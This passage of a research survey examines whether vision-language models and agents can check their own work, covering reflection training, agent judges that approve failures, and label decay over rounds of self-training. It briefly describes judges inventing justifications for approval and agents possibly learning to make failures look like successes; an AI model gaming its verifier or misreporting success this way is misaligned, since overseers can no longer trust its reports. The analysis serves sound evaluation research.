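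Neither measure isolates the effect of self-correction. Models may backtrack more on hard questions, which would lower the first figure even if backtracking helped. The second figure is low partly because a model that gets a question wrong may have few correct answers among its samples. The results give no sign of a large benefit, but they don't rule out a modest one.

The comparison with voting is more informative. Each model wrote four or eight answers to a question. The final answer was either the most common one or the one the model chose after reading them all, and the researchers ran this self-verification both with and without the image. The averages over the five models are:

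| Test | Answers per question | Self-verification with the image | Self-verification without the image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 4 | 41.0% | 41.9% | 47.0% |
| Geometry | 8 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| MathVista | 4 | 57.9% | 57.9% | 66.2% |
| MathVista | 8 | 59.1% | 57.7% | 67.5% |

Voting beat self-verification with the image in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, test and sample size, even though self-verification needed an extra call to the model. Part of the gap comes from models not following instructions. The VLAA-Thinker models, which had some of the largest losses, tended to solve the problem again when told to choose among the answers.

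In Wu and colleagues' tests, removing the image improved verification in ten combinations, worsened it in nine and made no difference in one. The average difference over all 20 was about 0.1 points. These results are more mixed than their claim that the models verified better without the image. The result is still striking, because a verifier that made good use of the image should do much worse without it.

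### Errors that clash with the rest of the picture

Reflection can sometimes catch a perception error without any new visual evidence. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (An, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a system in which a specialised classifier names the object in a photo and a vision-language model is then asked whether the photo contains it. If the answer is no or "not sure", the system asks about the classifier's next guess, up to the fifth. In one photo, the classifier mistook a man's cap for a bathing cap. GPT-4V rejected that label because the man seemed to be in uniform and no water was visible.

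The method was tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark. When LLaVA-1.6-34B checked only the images on which the classifier ResNet-50 was unsure, accuracy on a revised set of labels rose from 77.4% to 79.0%. On images where the classifier's confidence was below 0.5, accuracy on the original labels rose from 33.0% to 40.4%. But when LLaVA checked every image, overall accuracy on the revised labels fell to 76.9%, because LLaVA sometimes rejected correct guesses.

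This is not strictly self-correction, since the first guess comes from a different model, but one pairing comes close. LLaVA-1.6 receives images through CLIP-L/336p, the same model used as the classifier, so it had no better visual input for checking the guesses. Checking still raised accuracy on the images classified with low confidence from 38.2% to 41.7%. An and colleagues suggest that LLaVA translates image features into something close to words, which its language model can compare with its knowledge of the world.

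That explanation also suggests that a model can use common sense to catch implausible errors, such as a bathing cap at a political rally, but not plausible ones, such as an incorrect sales figure of 480.

### Training a model to look again

Two recent methods train a model to check its answers against the original image, without adding any visual evidence. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect to Inform*, call theirs Visual Re-Examination, or VRE:

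1. The model answers each training question eight times. The system sets aside questions that it always gets wrong.
2. For the rest, the model receives the image again along with its own earlier description. A prompt tells it to correct an error, recheck a detail or add something it missed.
3. The system keeps responses that end in the correct answer and trains the model on them.
4. GRPO then rewards correct answers, proper formatting and reflections that report new visual details.
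5. The improved model returns to questions it had failed, and its new correct solutions become further training data.

In one example, the model first counts one person in a small oil painting on a wall. During reflection, it detects that the figure is holding a child, who was visible from the start, and changes the answer to two.

VRE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 76.4% to 83.8% on V*-Bench, which tests the ability to find small details in large photos, and from 49.2% to 53.1% on MathVerse. Its ChartQA score rose from 83.7% to 88.8%. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 87.3% on the half of ChartQA written by people, but fell from 94.9% to 90.4% on the machine-generated half. A habit of rechecking may therefore harm answers that were already reliable, although other effects of the training could also explain the fall.

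Lv and colleagues describe VRE as self-evolving, but its training, like Agent0-VL's, used answer keys. A text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scores VRE's reflections without access to the image, so it can check whether a reflection claims to have found a new detail but not whether the detail is real. The only check on invented details is the reward for a correct final answer. Reinforcement learning also had to stop early, because performance peaked at around 100 steps and collapsed after 150.

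The VRE paper shows that the model's attention to the image rises during reflection, and presents this as evidence that the model does look again. VRE's reflections are also harder to predict from the preceding text than those of a rival method, with an average entropy of 1.08 against 0.66. Both findings are suggestive, but a hallucinated detail is hard to predict too. Training the same model on the same questions without any reflection would be a better control, but the paper's comparison of training stages does not include one.

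Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, train a model to judge its own answers. Their system, MOTIVE, prompts the model in five different ways to check each answer and averages the probabilities it gives to "yes". If the average is at least 0.5, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise the model tries again, up to three answers in total. During training, the system compares each verdict with the correct answer and penalises misplaced confidence.

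MOTIVE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 60.5% to 68.6%, compared with 63.6% for ordinary self-verification with a single prompt. Its decisions to accept or rethink an answer were correct 79.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for ordinary self-verification. In the paper's test of GRPO without the verification training, every score is identical to the untrained model's, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning to verify and how much from ordinary reinforcement learning.

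Zhu and colleagues justify the five prompts with a formula. If each prompt's estimate of reliability is right on average, has an error variance of at most $\sigma^2$, and its errors have a correlation of at most $\rho$ with those of the other prompts, then the average of $K$ estimates has an expected squared error of at most

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With five prompts and unrelated errors, this is $0.2\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, it is $0.84\sigma^2$, so the extra prompts barely help. A misread bar is worse because all five prompts may lead the model to the same false value. The estimates are then wrong on average, which violates the formula's first assumption, and adding more prompts won't correct them.

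Their preliminary tests also suggest that more checking can lower accuracy. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote its own checking questions, answered them and then judged its original answer. On TableVQA, which asks about images of tables, accuracy was 52.8% without checking, 53.7% with one checking question, 52.1% with two and 51.4% with three.

### Marking the place to look

*Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRROR, a system that turns each reflection into a request to inspect part of the image. One model first answers the question and names whatever it is uncertain about. A separate model, Molmo-7B, finds that item and marks it on the image, for example with a red dot. The first model then uses the marked image to revise its answer, and the cycle repeats until it requests no more checks.

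The mark adds another model's estimate of where the relevant object is, but no new detail about the scene. MIRROR therefore falls between looking at the same image again and receiving new visual evidence. It also relies on outside help during training, because its 24,000 training examples come from simulated lessons in which a teacher model had the correct answers.

Starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MIRROR raised accuracy from 68.7% to 82.0% on HallusionBench and from 86.5% to 94.4% on POPE, which asks whether particular objects appear in a photo. Zhang and colleagues separated the contributions of the parts on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills:

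| Version | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 56.6 |
| Untrained model with the marking tool | 57.9 |
| Untrained model, prompted to follow the full loop | 57.1 |
| MIRROR without loop or tool | 59.9 |
| MIRROR with the tool but no loop | 62.7 |
| Full MIRROR | 66.7 |

The tool and the loop did little for a model that had not learned to use them. MIRROR triggered another look on 19.8% of MM-Vet questions. It corrected a wrong answer in 69.0% of these cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3.5%. When the untrained model was prompted to follow the same loop, the rates were 28.5% and 15.0%.

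These correction rates probably overstate the benefit. Taken literally, they would mean that the loop added about 13 points to the overall test score, almost twice the 6.8 points that MIRROR gained from its loop and tool combined. MM-Vet gives partial credit, which might explain some of the discrepancy.

On charts, MIRROR rarely looked at the image again. It finished 98.7% of ChartQA questions in a single round, yet about 12% of its final answers were wrong. Most of those errors never triggered a check because the model was confident in its reading. An inspection tool helps only when something prompts the model to inspect the right part of the image, so the misread bar would also go unchecked if the model were confident in its 480.

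### Showing the model its own guess

*Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Yin and Durrett, 2026) provides the clearest case of new visual evidence. In one of its tasks, the model must give the coordinates of an item in a table or chart. After each guess, the environment returns a small crop of the image, centred on the guess and marked with a red dot. In another task, the model plans a path across a map with holes and walls, and the environment draws the proposed path. The new image isn't marked right or wrong, but a dot beside the wrong number makes the mistake visible.

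Untrained models made poor use of this feedback. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to locate a value in a table, it repeated its earlier guess in 76.8% of attempts.

The training method, VRRL, starts with examples of recovery from wrong guesses and then applies GRPO with three additions:

- **Masking earlier turns.** In a trajectory with $T$ turns, the system picks a random turn $k$ and trains only on turns $k$ to $T$. The model still sees the earlier turns. If it guesses wrongly twice and then recovers, ordinary GRPO would reinforce the two bad guesses along with the recovery, because every turn shares the same advantage. Masking makes that less likely.
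- **Restarting from failures.** The system stores unsuccessful attempts, removes the decision to stop and has the model continue from there. This keeps up the supply of mistakes to practise on as the model improves.
- **Partial credit.** A trajectory that ends in a wrong answer still earns some reward if its guesses moved closer to the target.

Tang and colleagues trained their models on small tables and tested them on larger ones, on values inside tables, and on bar charts and scatter plots. With their method, the 7B model averaged 78.4% on these unfamiliar tasks, compared with 73.2% after ordinary GRPO with visual feedback and 70.2% after GRPO with a single guess. The method's parts depended on one another. With the 3B model, masking alone lowered the average from 40.0% to 37.5%, while all three additions together raised it to 45.7%.

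The navigation results show more directly that the later turns matter, because they compare a model's accuracy with and without its revisions. On maps larger than those used in training, revision added 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 23.0 for Qwen3-VL-4B. Models trained with ordinary GRPO stopped after their first proposal, so they gained nothing. They had learned to reflect in the previous training stage, but rewarding only the final answer taught them not to.

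VRRL requires an answer that the environment can draw on the image. On a bar chart, for example, a dot marking the model's answer could show that it had picked the bar for the wrong year. If the model had picked the right bar but misread its height, the dot would not expose the error, although the crop might make the height easier to read.

Some systems try to draw other kinds of answers. In *InEx*, by Yang, Yuan and colleagues, an image editor alters the original picture to match the model's answer, and another component measures how similar the two pictures are. A large difference suggests that the answer described something that was not there. The system also checks the answer against a detailed caption. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on POPE's hardest questions about everyday photos rose from 76.0% to 86.0%. This gain comes from the combined method, so it does not show how much the edited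 picture contributed. An image editor is also unlikely to change a chart's bar from 430 to 480 precisely enough for the comparison to work.

### Which errors a second look can repair

A model that looks at an image again can correct a faulty calculation, a visible detail it overlooked, or an identification that clashes with the surroundings. It can also correct a misplaced guess once the environment draws it. There is much weaker evidence that it can correct a value it misreads the same way every time it sees the image. That probably requires a better view, such as an enlarged crop, or a different reader. A crop is most useful when the model shrinks large images before processing them, because it can restore detail lost in the shrinking.

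The experiments on the four training methods don't show how much new visual evidence matters, because the versions they compare also differ in training, number of turns or amount of computation. For example, MIRROR's versions used between 99 and 162 tokens per question on MM-Vet. VRRL's single-guess baseline lacked both feedback and a chance to revise.

A fair test would give one trained model the same budget of text and image tokens under two conditions. In one, the model would see an enlarged crop of the relevant region when it checked its answer, and in the other it would see the original image again. A majority vote with the same budget would be a baseline, since voting often beat self-verification. Researchers would also have to label each initial mistake as a perception error or a reasoning error. If the crop corrected many more perception errors than the repeated image did, the benefit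 would come from the new evidence. If the two did equally well, the gains would more likely come from training or the extra computation.

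## Can an agent tell when its own attempt has failed?

An attempt at a web task leaves a record of screenshots and actions, most of which may look sensible even if the attempt failed. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early effort to judge such records with a vision-language model. The model received the user's request, the agent's actions and the final screenshot, and decided whether the task was complete.

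One version used GPT-4V alone. In another, a smaller vision-language model described the screenshot and a language model judged the description. The researchers hid the request from the describing model because seeing it made the model more likely to invent details that the request called for.

On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, GPT-4V's verdicts matched those of the benchmark's checking scripts on 80.6% of attempts. The best version, which combined descriptions with GPT-4, matched on 82.1%. But the agent completed only about 15% of the tasks, so rejecting every attempt would have matched the scripts about 85% of the time.

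The verdicts were still useful. When a Reflexion agent used GPT-4V's verdicts to identify its failed attempts, its success rate rose from about 16% to 20%, a relative gain of 29%. The researchers also used verdicts to choose training data for an agent that operates Android phones. That agent completed 15 of 96 test tasks at first, about 19 after training on all its own attempts, and 26 after training only on the steps that the judge rated helpful. An imperfect judge can therefore improve an agent, as the generation-verification gap predicts.

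Pan and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4V misjudged whether an agent had completed its task, and attributed about half of these errors to faulty reasoning and only about 5% to misreading the screenshot.

### Judges that approve too much

Andrade and colleagues tested judges on about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash made the web attempts and succeeded on 47% of them. UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised for operating screens, made the desktop attempts and succeeded on 22%. The researchers count more than 13 model families in their study, although the 14 judges in the main comparison come from four developers.

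All 14 judges accepted at least 80% of the successful attempts, and most accepted over 90%, but they were much worse at catching failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 94% of successes and caught 55% of failures. Four judges caught only 34% to 44% of failures, which is below the paper's headline figure of "as low as 50%". GPT-5, the best of them all, caught 78%. Newer models may do better, since the stronger judges generally caught more failures.

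Agreement bias often comes with a plausible explanation. In one web task, the agent had to find the location of an advertised item. It answered immediately, without opening the advertisement. The judge approved, explaining that the location was "given on the product page", but that page did not appear anywhere in the record.

The researchers tried several ways to make Gemini 2.5 Flash a better judge of the web attempts:

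| Judging method | Successes accepted | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without written reasoning | 91% | 44% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 47% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with "partial success" removed as an option | 90% | 36% |
| Majority of eight verdicts | 92% | 48% |
| Pan and colleagues' instructions for each type of task | 83% | 53% |
| Extended thinking | 90% | 55% |
| Extended thinking with a majority vote | 91% | 55% |

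Extra computation helped a little, but voting hardly helped. When the researchers sampled repeated verdicts on failed web attempts, only 48% of the verdicts were correct, so taking a majority vote could add little accuracy. Asking for a confidence score also helped little, because 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the scale.

### Whether the judge shares the agent's model

In many of these tests, the judge and the agent were different models, so the results do not directly measure self-judgment. In the web attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of the failures of an agent built on the same model, but 63% of the failures of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

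The Gemini 2.5 agent was the most capable of the three, so its failures were probably harder to spot, which could explain some of this apparent leniency towards its own work. Several judges from other developers missed about as many failures on the same attempts. Qwen3-32B caught 49% of the failures, GPT-4.1 caught 52% and Llama 4 Maverick 42%, although the stronger GPT-5 caught 71%. Agreement bias therefore affects a model that judges its own attempts, but it doesn't seem to come mainly from self-preference, so replacing the judge with another model of similar ability is unlikely to fix it.

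The experiments are limited evidence about self-evolving agents for two reasons. First, the judges saw screenshots and actions but not the agent's reasoning, and an agent that rereads its own justification might be even more lenient. Second, no one trained the agents on the verdicts, and such training could teach an agent to produce failures that look like successes.

### How many accepted attempts are failures

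Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts, and its judge accepts 90% of successes and 50% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 27 of the 30 successes and 35 of the 70 failures, so 35 of the 62 accepted attempts (56%) are failures.

When an agent succeeds 10% of the time, 83% of the attempts its judge accepts are failures. With the same judge, that share falls to 19% for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. The judge's acceptances are therefore least reliable when the agent is weak and has the most to learn.

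Filtering still helps in the example, raising the share of successes from 30% to 44%. But the judge's mistakes are systematic. A judge that overlooks a missing price comparison once may overlook it every time, and would then keep rewarding an agent that always buys the first search result without comparing prices.

Reflexion has a different problem, because the agent stops trying once the judge accepts an attempt. In the example, the judge accepts 35 of the 70 failures, so the agent never retries them. Even if every retry succeeded, the success rate would be only 65%.

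### Stating the standard before seeing the attempt

Andrade and colleagues noticed that the models often knew what a good attempt would look like, but did not apply this knowledge when judging. Their remedy, self-grounded verification, separates the two steps:

1. The model sees the request and the first screenshot, but not the attempt. It describes how people usually complete such a task.
2. The model receives its own description along with the full record of the attempt, and gives a verdict.

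In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It searched for "deodorant killer" and put the first result in the cart. An ordinary judge rated this a success. With the new method, the model first wrote that a shopper would sort the results by price, inspect the packaging and check out. It then flagged that the agent had not checked the packaging or compared prices.

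With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 71% of failures on the web tasks, up from 47%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 90% to 84%. All 14 judges caught more failures on the web and desktop tasks combined. GPT-4.1 Mini improved most, from 40% to 65%, and GPT-5 rose from 78% to 87%.

When the model wrote its description and verdict in a single response, it caught 49% of failures. Splitting the same instructions into two steps raised this to 67%. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that has already seen the attempt tends to describe a standard that fits it. Giving an ordinary judge a web search tool brought no improvement. These results are the strongest evidence for internal signals on agent tasks, because the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to use it at the right time.

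Better verdicts also improved the agents. When agents used Reflexion on the web tasks, the judge's verdicts raised the success rate by up to 10.4 percentage points, about half the gain that the scripts' verdicts produced. Letting the judge intervene during an attempt raised the success rate from 45% to 54% on the web tasks and from 22% to 27% on the desktop tasks. With an ordinary judge, the rates were 46% and 24%.

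In a robot simulation, the judge monitored an arm as it assembled a hook and hung a tool on it, and could trigger a new plan. The success rate rose from 24% to 32% with this judge but fell to 16% with an ordinary one. Each condition had 50 trials, so each change amounts to only four trials. The researchers did not measure how accurately the judges graded finished attempts.

A stricter judge also rejects more successes, and evidence is mixed on how much this matters. Pan and colleagues found in a preliminary study that wrongly rejecting a success did more harm than accepting a failure, because an agent that had to start again nearly always failed. In Andrade and colleagues' web experiment, the judge wrongly rejected attempts on 7.4% of the tasks, but only 0.8% of the tasks became failures as a result. Their agent was stronger and could continue from where it stopped instead of starting again.

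Some of these rejections were arguably right. The benchmark's scripts sometimes counted an attempt as a success when the agent bought the first search result without checking that it was the cheapest. Andrade and colleagues had already fixed many errors in the scripts. The original versions accepted only 58% of a set of attempts that people considered successful.

Self-grounded verification leaves many failures undetected. If 30% of attempts succeed, Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rates on the web tasks imply that 45% of the attempts it accepts are failures. For GPT-5, using its error rates on both kinds of task, the figure is 26%. Many of the remaining mistakes come from perception, such as miscounting the objects in a picture, and a description of how to do the task cannot correct them.

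### More reliable judges of screen tasks

Other judges apply the same idea in more steps. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes criteria from the request before it sees the attempt. For each criterion, it picks the most relevant screenshots from the whole record. It then scores the criteria with and without the screenshots, which exposes claims that the images do not support. A separate check looks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the cart.

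This judge accepted between 1% and 8% of failed attempts, while two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, accepted at least 45% and 22%. It ran on GPT-5.2 and the earlier judges used GPT-4o and o4-mini, so part of the improvement may come from the newer model. A human expert refined the judge's design over 32 experiments in three weeks, comparing each version's verdicts with human labels.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports similar accuracy for a judge that selects training data. Three people graded attempts from 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. Of 480 attempts the judge had accepted, 475 were fully successful and five were partly successful. Of 480 it had rejected, 25 were successful.

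Both results concern a judge at one point in time. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports checks of its judge during training. In its system, ACuRL, an agent explores a program such as a spreadsheet or an email client, and GPT-5 writes practice tasks to suit the agent's current ability. The judge, GPT-5-mini, compares the screen before and after each attempt and must cite a screenshot or action as evidence for each requirement. The agent then trains on the judge's verdicts with a version of GRPO.

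People checked 288 of the agent's own attempts, 96 from each of three rounds. The judge's precision, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, was 98.0% in the first round, 89.1% in the second and 95.8% in the third. Each figure is based on at most 96 attempts, so a few verdicts could explain the dip. The agents also improved by 3 to 29 percentage points on benchmark tasks scored by scripts, so they had not merely learned to get attempts past the judge.

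These results show that agreement bias can be avoided on screen tasks, but they don't show that an agent can judge itself, because GPT-5-mini was separate from the two smaller models that learned from its judgments.

The judge's high precision also depends on how often the agent succeeded. The published percentages imply that 50% to 60% of the checked attempts succeeded, and that the judge accepted about 11% of failures in the second round. With the same error rates and a success rate of 9%, precision would fall to about 45%. Xue and colleagues found a similar result when they compared the judge's verdicts with those of scripts on attempts by other agents. For an agent built on o3, whose success rate works out at about 9%, precision was only 42.1%, even though the judge and the scripts agreed on 89.4% of attempts.

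### Robots and the problem of contact

Robot tasks are harder to judge from pictures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collects 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, mostly recordings of real robot arms. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally; in the rest, people staged the mistake or altered the record afterwards. The paper tests 13 judges on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught, where guessing scores 0.50.

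The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Judges did well when an object's final position showed the outcome, but badly on contact-rich assembly, in which parts must touch or fit together precisely. On these tasks, the best score was 0.60 and the average was 0.52, barely better than guessing. A peg that stops just short of the bottom of its hole looks much like one that is fully inserted.

The researchers also found that the judges tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. More reasoning did not remove this bias, and wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning. A majority vote among the three best judges scored 0.78 overall and 0.55 on assembly, while the best judge alone scored 0.76 overall. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from.

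Enlarging the relevant part of the image helped more. Gemini 3 Flash first used four frames, without the outcome label, to mark the region that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. It then judged the attempt from a crop of that region. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, but on assembly it reached only 0.591, up from 0.567.

Part of the problem with assembly may be that the video does not show whether the parts fit. Four of the sources also recorded sound or the forces on the robot's arm, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the judges only images and instructions. Their results therefore cannot show whether the judges missed visible evidence or the camera never captured it.

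### When no screen or camera shows the outcome

Some outcomes don't appear on screen. An agent that exports a report, for example, may end on the same screen whether or not the file reached the right folder. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives file changes, application settings and background processes as examples of states that screenshots can miss.

If a success and a failure produce the same record, a judge that sees only the record cannot distinguish them, no matter how capable it is or how well it states the standard beforehand. Jiang calls a method of self-evolution "blocked" in settings where it cannot observe the outcome it must judge.

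The way out is to collect more evidence. Cui and colleagues built a judge, VAGEN, that starts with the cheapest source:

1. It looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's plans and reasoning.
2. If these do not settle the matter, it looks back at earlier screenshots.
3. If doubt remains, it investigates the environment itself by running commands or opening programs, for example to see whether a file exists.

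Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of a set of desktop tasks as an agent, and reached the right verdict on 83.1% as a judge of this kind. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that checking is easier than doing. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a judge can be right half the time by guessing, while an agent that acts at random would complete almost nothing. But inspecting a folder does supply information that reflecting on the screenshots can't. A force reading or a gentle pull could supply similar information about the robot's peg.

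### Checking the judge as the agent changes

A judge can become less reliable during training even if it never changes. The agent learns to produce whatever the judge accepts, so any type of failure the judge misses may become more common. The judge's accuracy on old attempts or another agent's attempts cannot reveal this. Researchers would need to audit the current agent's attempts in every round.

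Each audit should sample accepted and rejected attempts separately, as *CUA-Universe* did, and people should grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The graders would also need files, logs or sensor readings to check outcomes that the screen or camera does not show. The audit could then report the agent's success rate and both of the judge's error rates, rather than precision alone, which depends on all three. The samples need to be large, because even if 100 accepted attempts contain no failures, the true share of failures could still be about 3% at 95% confidence.

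Researchers could test whether an agent can judge itself by having three judges mark the same attempts: the current agent, a frozen copy of the starting model, and an unrelated model of similar ability. If the current agent increasingly accepted failures that the other two caught, training would be making its judgment worse. If all three missed the same failures, the more likely causes would be a shared weakness or missing evidence. Xue and colleagues' audit comes closest to this design, but it covers only three rounds, and its judge did not learn along with the agent.

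## Do the gains survive many rounds of self-training?

A judge that learns along with the agent may become more accurate, or it may pick up the agent's new mistakes. After a round of training, the updated model writes the next questions, produces the answers that serve as labels and, in some systems, compares its own responses. Suppose one round teaches the shopping agent to treat frosted plastic as opaque. In the next round, the agent may write a question that assumes this, vote for the wrong answer to a sound question, or approve the purchase of a frosted case, and training then reinforces the mistake.

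A moving verifier is the current model or a recent copy of it, so its biases change with the agent's. A frozen verifier keeps its starting weights. If a frozen verifier mistakes a frosted case for an opaque one in the first round, it will make the same mistake in the tenth, while a moving verifier may have stopped making it by then or extended it to every frosted case in the shop. But the agent can learn what fools a frozen verifier, and the verifier never benefits from what the agent learns. TTRL's gains, by contrast, came partly from votes that improved along with the model.

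Many systems combine the two. In VisPlay, the Reasoner stays frozen while it scores and labels questions, then trains at the end of each round. *Video-Zero* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the same alternation to video. Its Questioner picks a segment of an unlabelled clip and writes a question about it. The Solver answers several times, each time giving start and end times for the evidence. The most common answer becomes the label, and the median start and end times from the responses that gave it become the target span.

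### Why the labels get worse

Both projects used a separate model to estimate the accuracy of their labels. VisPlay's label accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.0% over three rounds, and Video-Zero's fell from 64.5% to 37.5% over five. The Questioner's reward favours questions that are difficult for the current model, so even a voter that never changed would make more mistakes in later rounds. Accumulating errors may also have contributed to the decline.

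Let $L(j,k)$ be the accuracy of votes by the model that has completed $j$ rounds, on the questions written in round $k$. VisPlay's audit gives $L(0,1) = 72$, $L(1,2) = 65$ and $L(2,3) = 61$, so the voter and the questions change together. The total decline splits into two parts:

$$L(2,3) - L(0,1) = \big[L(2,1) - L(0,1)\big] + \big[L(2,3) - L(2,1)\big].$$

The first bracket isolates the change in the voter by comparing two voters on the same questions, while the second compares two sets of questions with the same voter. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the first round's questions, having people answer them, and running every later model's vote on that fixed set. Jiang gives a related reason for fixed tests: an agent that can choose its own evaluation tasks could raise its score by choosing easier ones.

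Both papers report something close to this, because they tested single answers from each round's model on each round's questions. The table compares the untrained model, the model that voted on each set of questions, and the vote itself. Each figure is based on about 200 questions, so it could be off by about seven points.

| System and round | Untrained model, single answer | Voting model, single answer | Vote |
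|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay 1 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 72.0% |
| VisPlay 2 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| VisPlay 3 | 36.0% | 41.5% | 61.0% |
| Video-Zero 1 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Video-Zero 2 | 46.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Video-Zero 3 | 41.5% | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| Video-Zero 4 | 37.5% | 33.5% | 40.5% |
| Video-Zero 5 | 33.0% | 33.5% | 37.5% |

In Video-Zero, harder questions could explain almost all of the decline in label accuracy. From the first question set to the last, label accuracy fell by 27 points and the untrained model's accuracy fell by 26. In every round, voting was 4 to 7 points more accurate than a single answer. By the fourth round, however, the trained Solver answered its own new questions no better than the untrained model did, so a frozen copy of the starting model might have labelled them just as well.

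VisPlay's decline looks different. The untrained model lost only 3 points across the three sets, and the voting model's single answers were slightly more accurate in the third round than in the first. But voting added 33 points in the first round and only 19.5 in the third. Voting helps when wrong answers differ from one another, so the smaller gain is consistent with the model's errors becoming more alike, as the sharpening argument predicts. VisPlay also describes a shift in the questions from counting objects to multi-step inference, which could also have changed how varied the wrong answers were.

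Accuracy on single answers to the first round's questions also moved in opposite directions. VisPlay's Reasoner improved from 44.0% after one round to 49.0% after three, so its falling label accuracy is compatible with a model that is still getting better. Video-Zero's Solver fell from 66.0% after one round to 60.5% after five, barely above the untrained model's 59.0%. With samples this small, that drop could be chance, so neither audit establishes that errors accumulate from round to round.

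The reference answers add to the uncertainty because they also come from models. The reference model makes more mistakes as questions get harder, so some correct labels count as wrong. The VisPlay paper acknowledges that the method has no definitive way to verify its own data or prevent errors from accumulating.

### Rising averages and falling skills

With VisPlay, a model's average score can rise while a particular skill declines. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 36.24 on MM-Vet, which tests mixed visual skills. Its score rose to 48.62 in the first round, then fell to 44.50 in the second and 38.07 in the third, losing most of the gain. Meanwhile, the reported average over seven benchmarks rose from 44.16 to 47.27. Ordinary GRPO training on human-written questions and answers for the same image collection gave 49.5 on MM-Vet, so training on these images does not necessarily cause the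 loss.

The other two models did not improve steadily. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average was 44.53 after the first round, 40.97 after the second and 48.61 after the third, so the second round undid nearly all of the first round's gain. MiMo-VL-7B's reported average rose from 43.56 before training to 45.69 after three rounds. But the plain mean of its seven printed scores fell from 52.4 to 51.3, largely because its HallusionBench score dropped from 87.17 to 74.55.

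Video-Zero improved for longer. Qwen3-VL-4B's average score on five measures of how well it locates events in a video rose from 23.1 before training to 27.3 after one round, 33.0 after four and 32.8 after five. It kept improving even as most of its new labels became wrong. The time spans probably explain this. Without the reward for matching the target span, the average was 22.9, no better than the untrained model's. A Solver can find the right scene and still misname what happens in it, so a wrong answer may come with a useful span.

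Choosing when to stop requires information that the loop lacks. Video-Zero's headline results use each benchmark's best round, so no single model achieved them all. On MMVU, a test of expert-level video reasoning, the 4B model scored 66.56 in its best round but 64.96 in the fourth. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) re-implements Video-Zero and stops training after two rounds without improvement on validation data, which is a sensible rule but relies on an outside measure of success.

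### Eight rounds of Marvo

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, trained an agent that writes Python code to inspect images. In their system, Marvo, a challenger looks at an unlabelled image and writes a multiple-choice question along with its answer, $y$. The challenger's reward is

$$r = P(\text{solver picks } y \mid \text{tools}) - P(\text{solver picks } y \mid \text{no tools}).$$

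If the solver picks the intended answer 75% of the time with tools and 25% without them, the challenger's expected reward is 0.5. This reward favours questions where tools make a difference. The solver then trains on questions where only some of its attempts match the challenger's answer, and is rewarded when it matches that answer.

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this game settles when the solver always picks $y$ with tools. The proof does not require $y$ to be correct, so the game would also settle if the challenger and solver agreed on the same wrong answers. The solver would then have nothing left to learn from those questions.

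Over three rounds, Marvo raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score from 36.6 to 43.7. Progress was also steadier than with R-Zero, a similar method that rewards questions the solver is uncertain about. Across two models, seven benchmarks and three rounds, scores fell in 5 of 42 cases with Marvo and in 9 with R-Zero. The largest drop was 0.7 points with Marvo and 5.5 with R-Zero.

The researchers then extended Marvo to eight rounds:

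| Benchmark | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (visual mathematics) | 63.2 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| MathVision-Mini (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 24.0 | 23.4 | 23.7 |
| V* (small details in large photos) | 77.5 | 78.5 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| TIR-Bench (problems that require image tools) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 21.0 |

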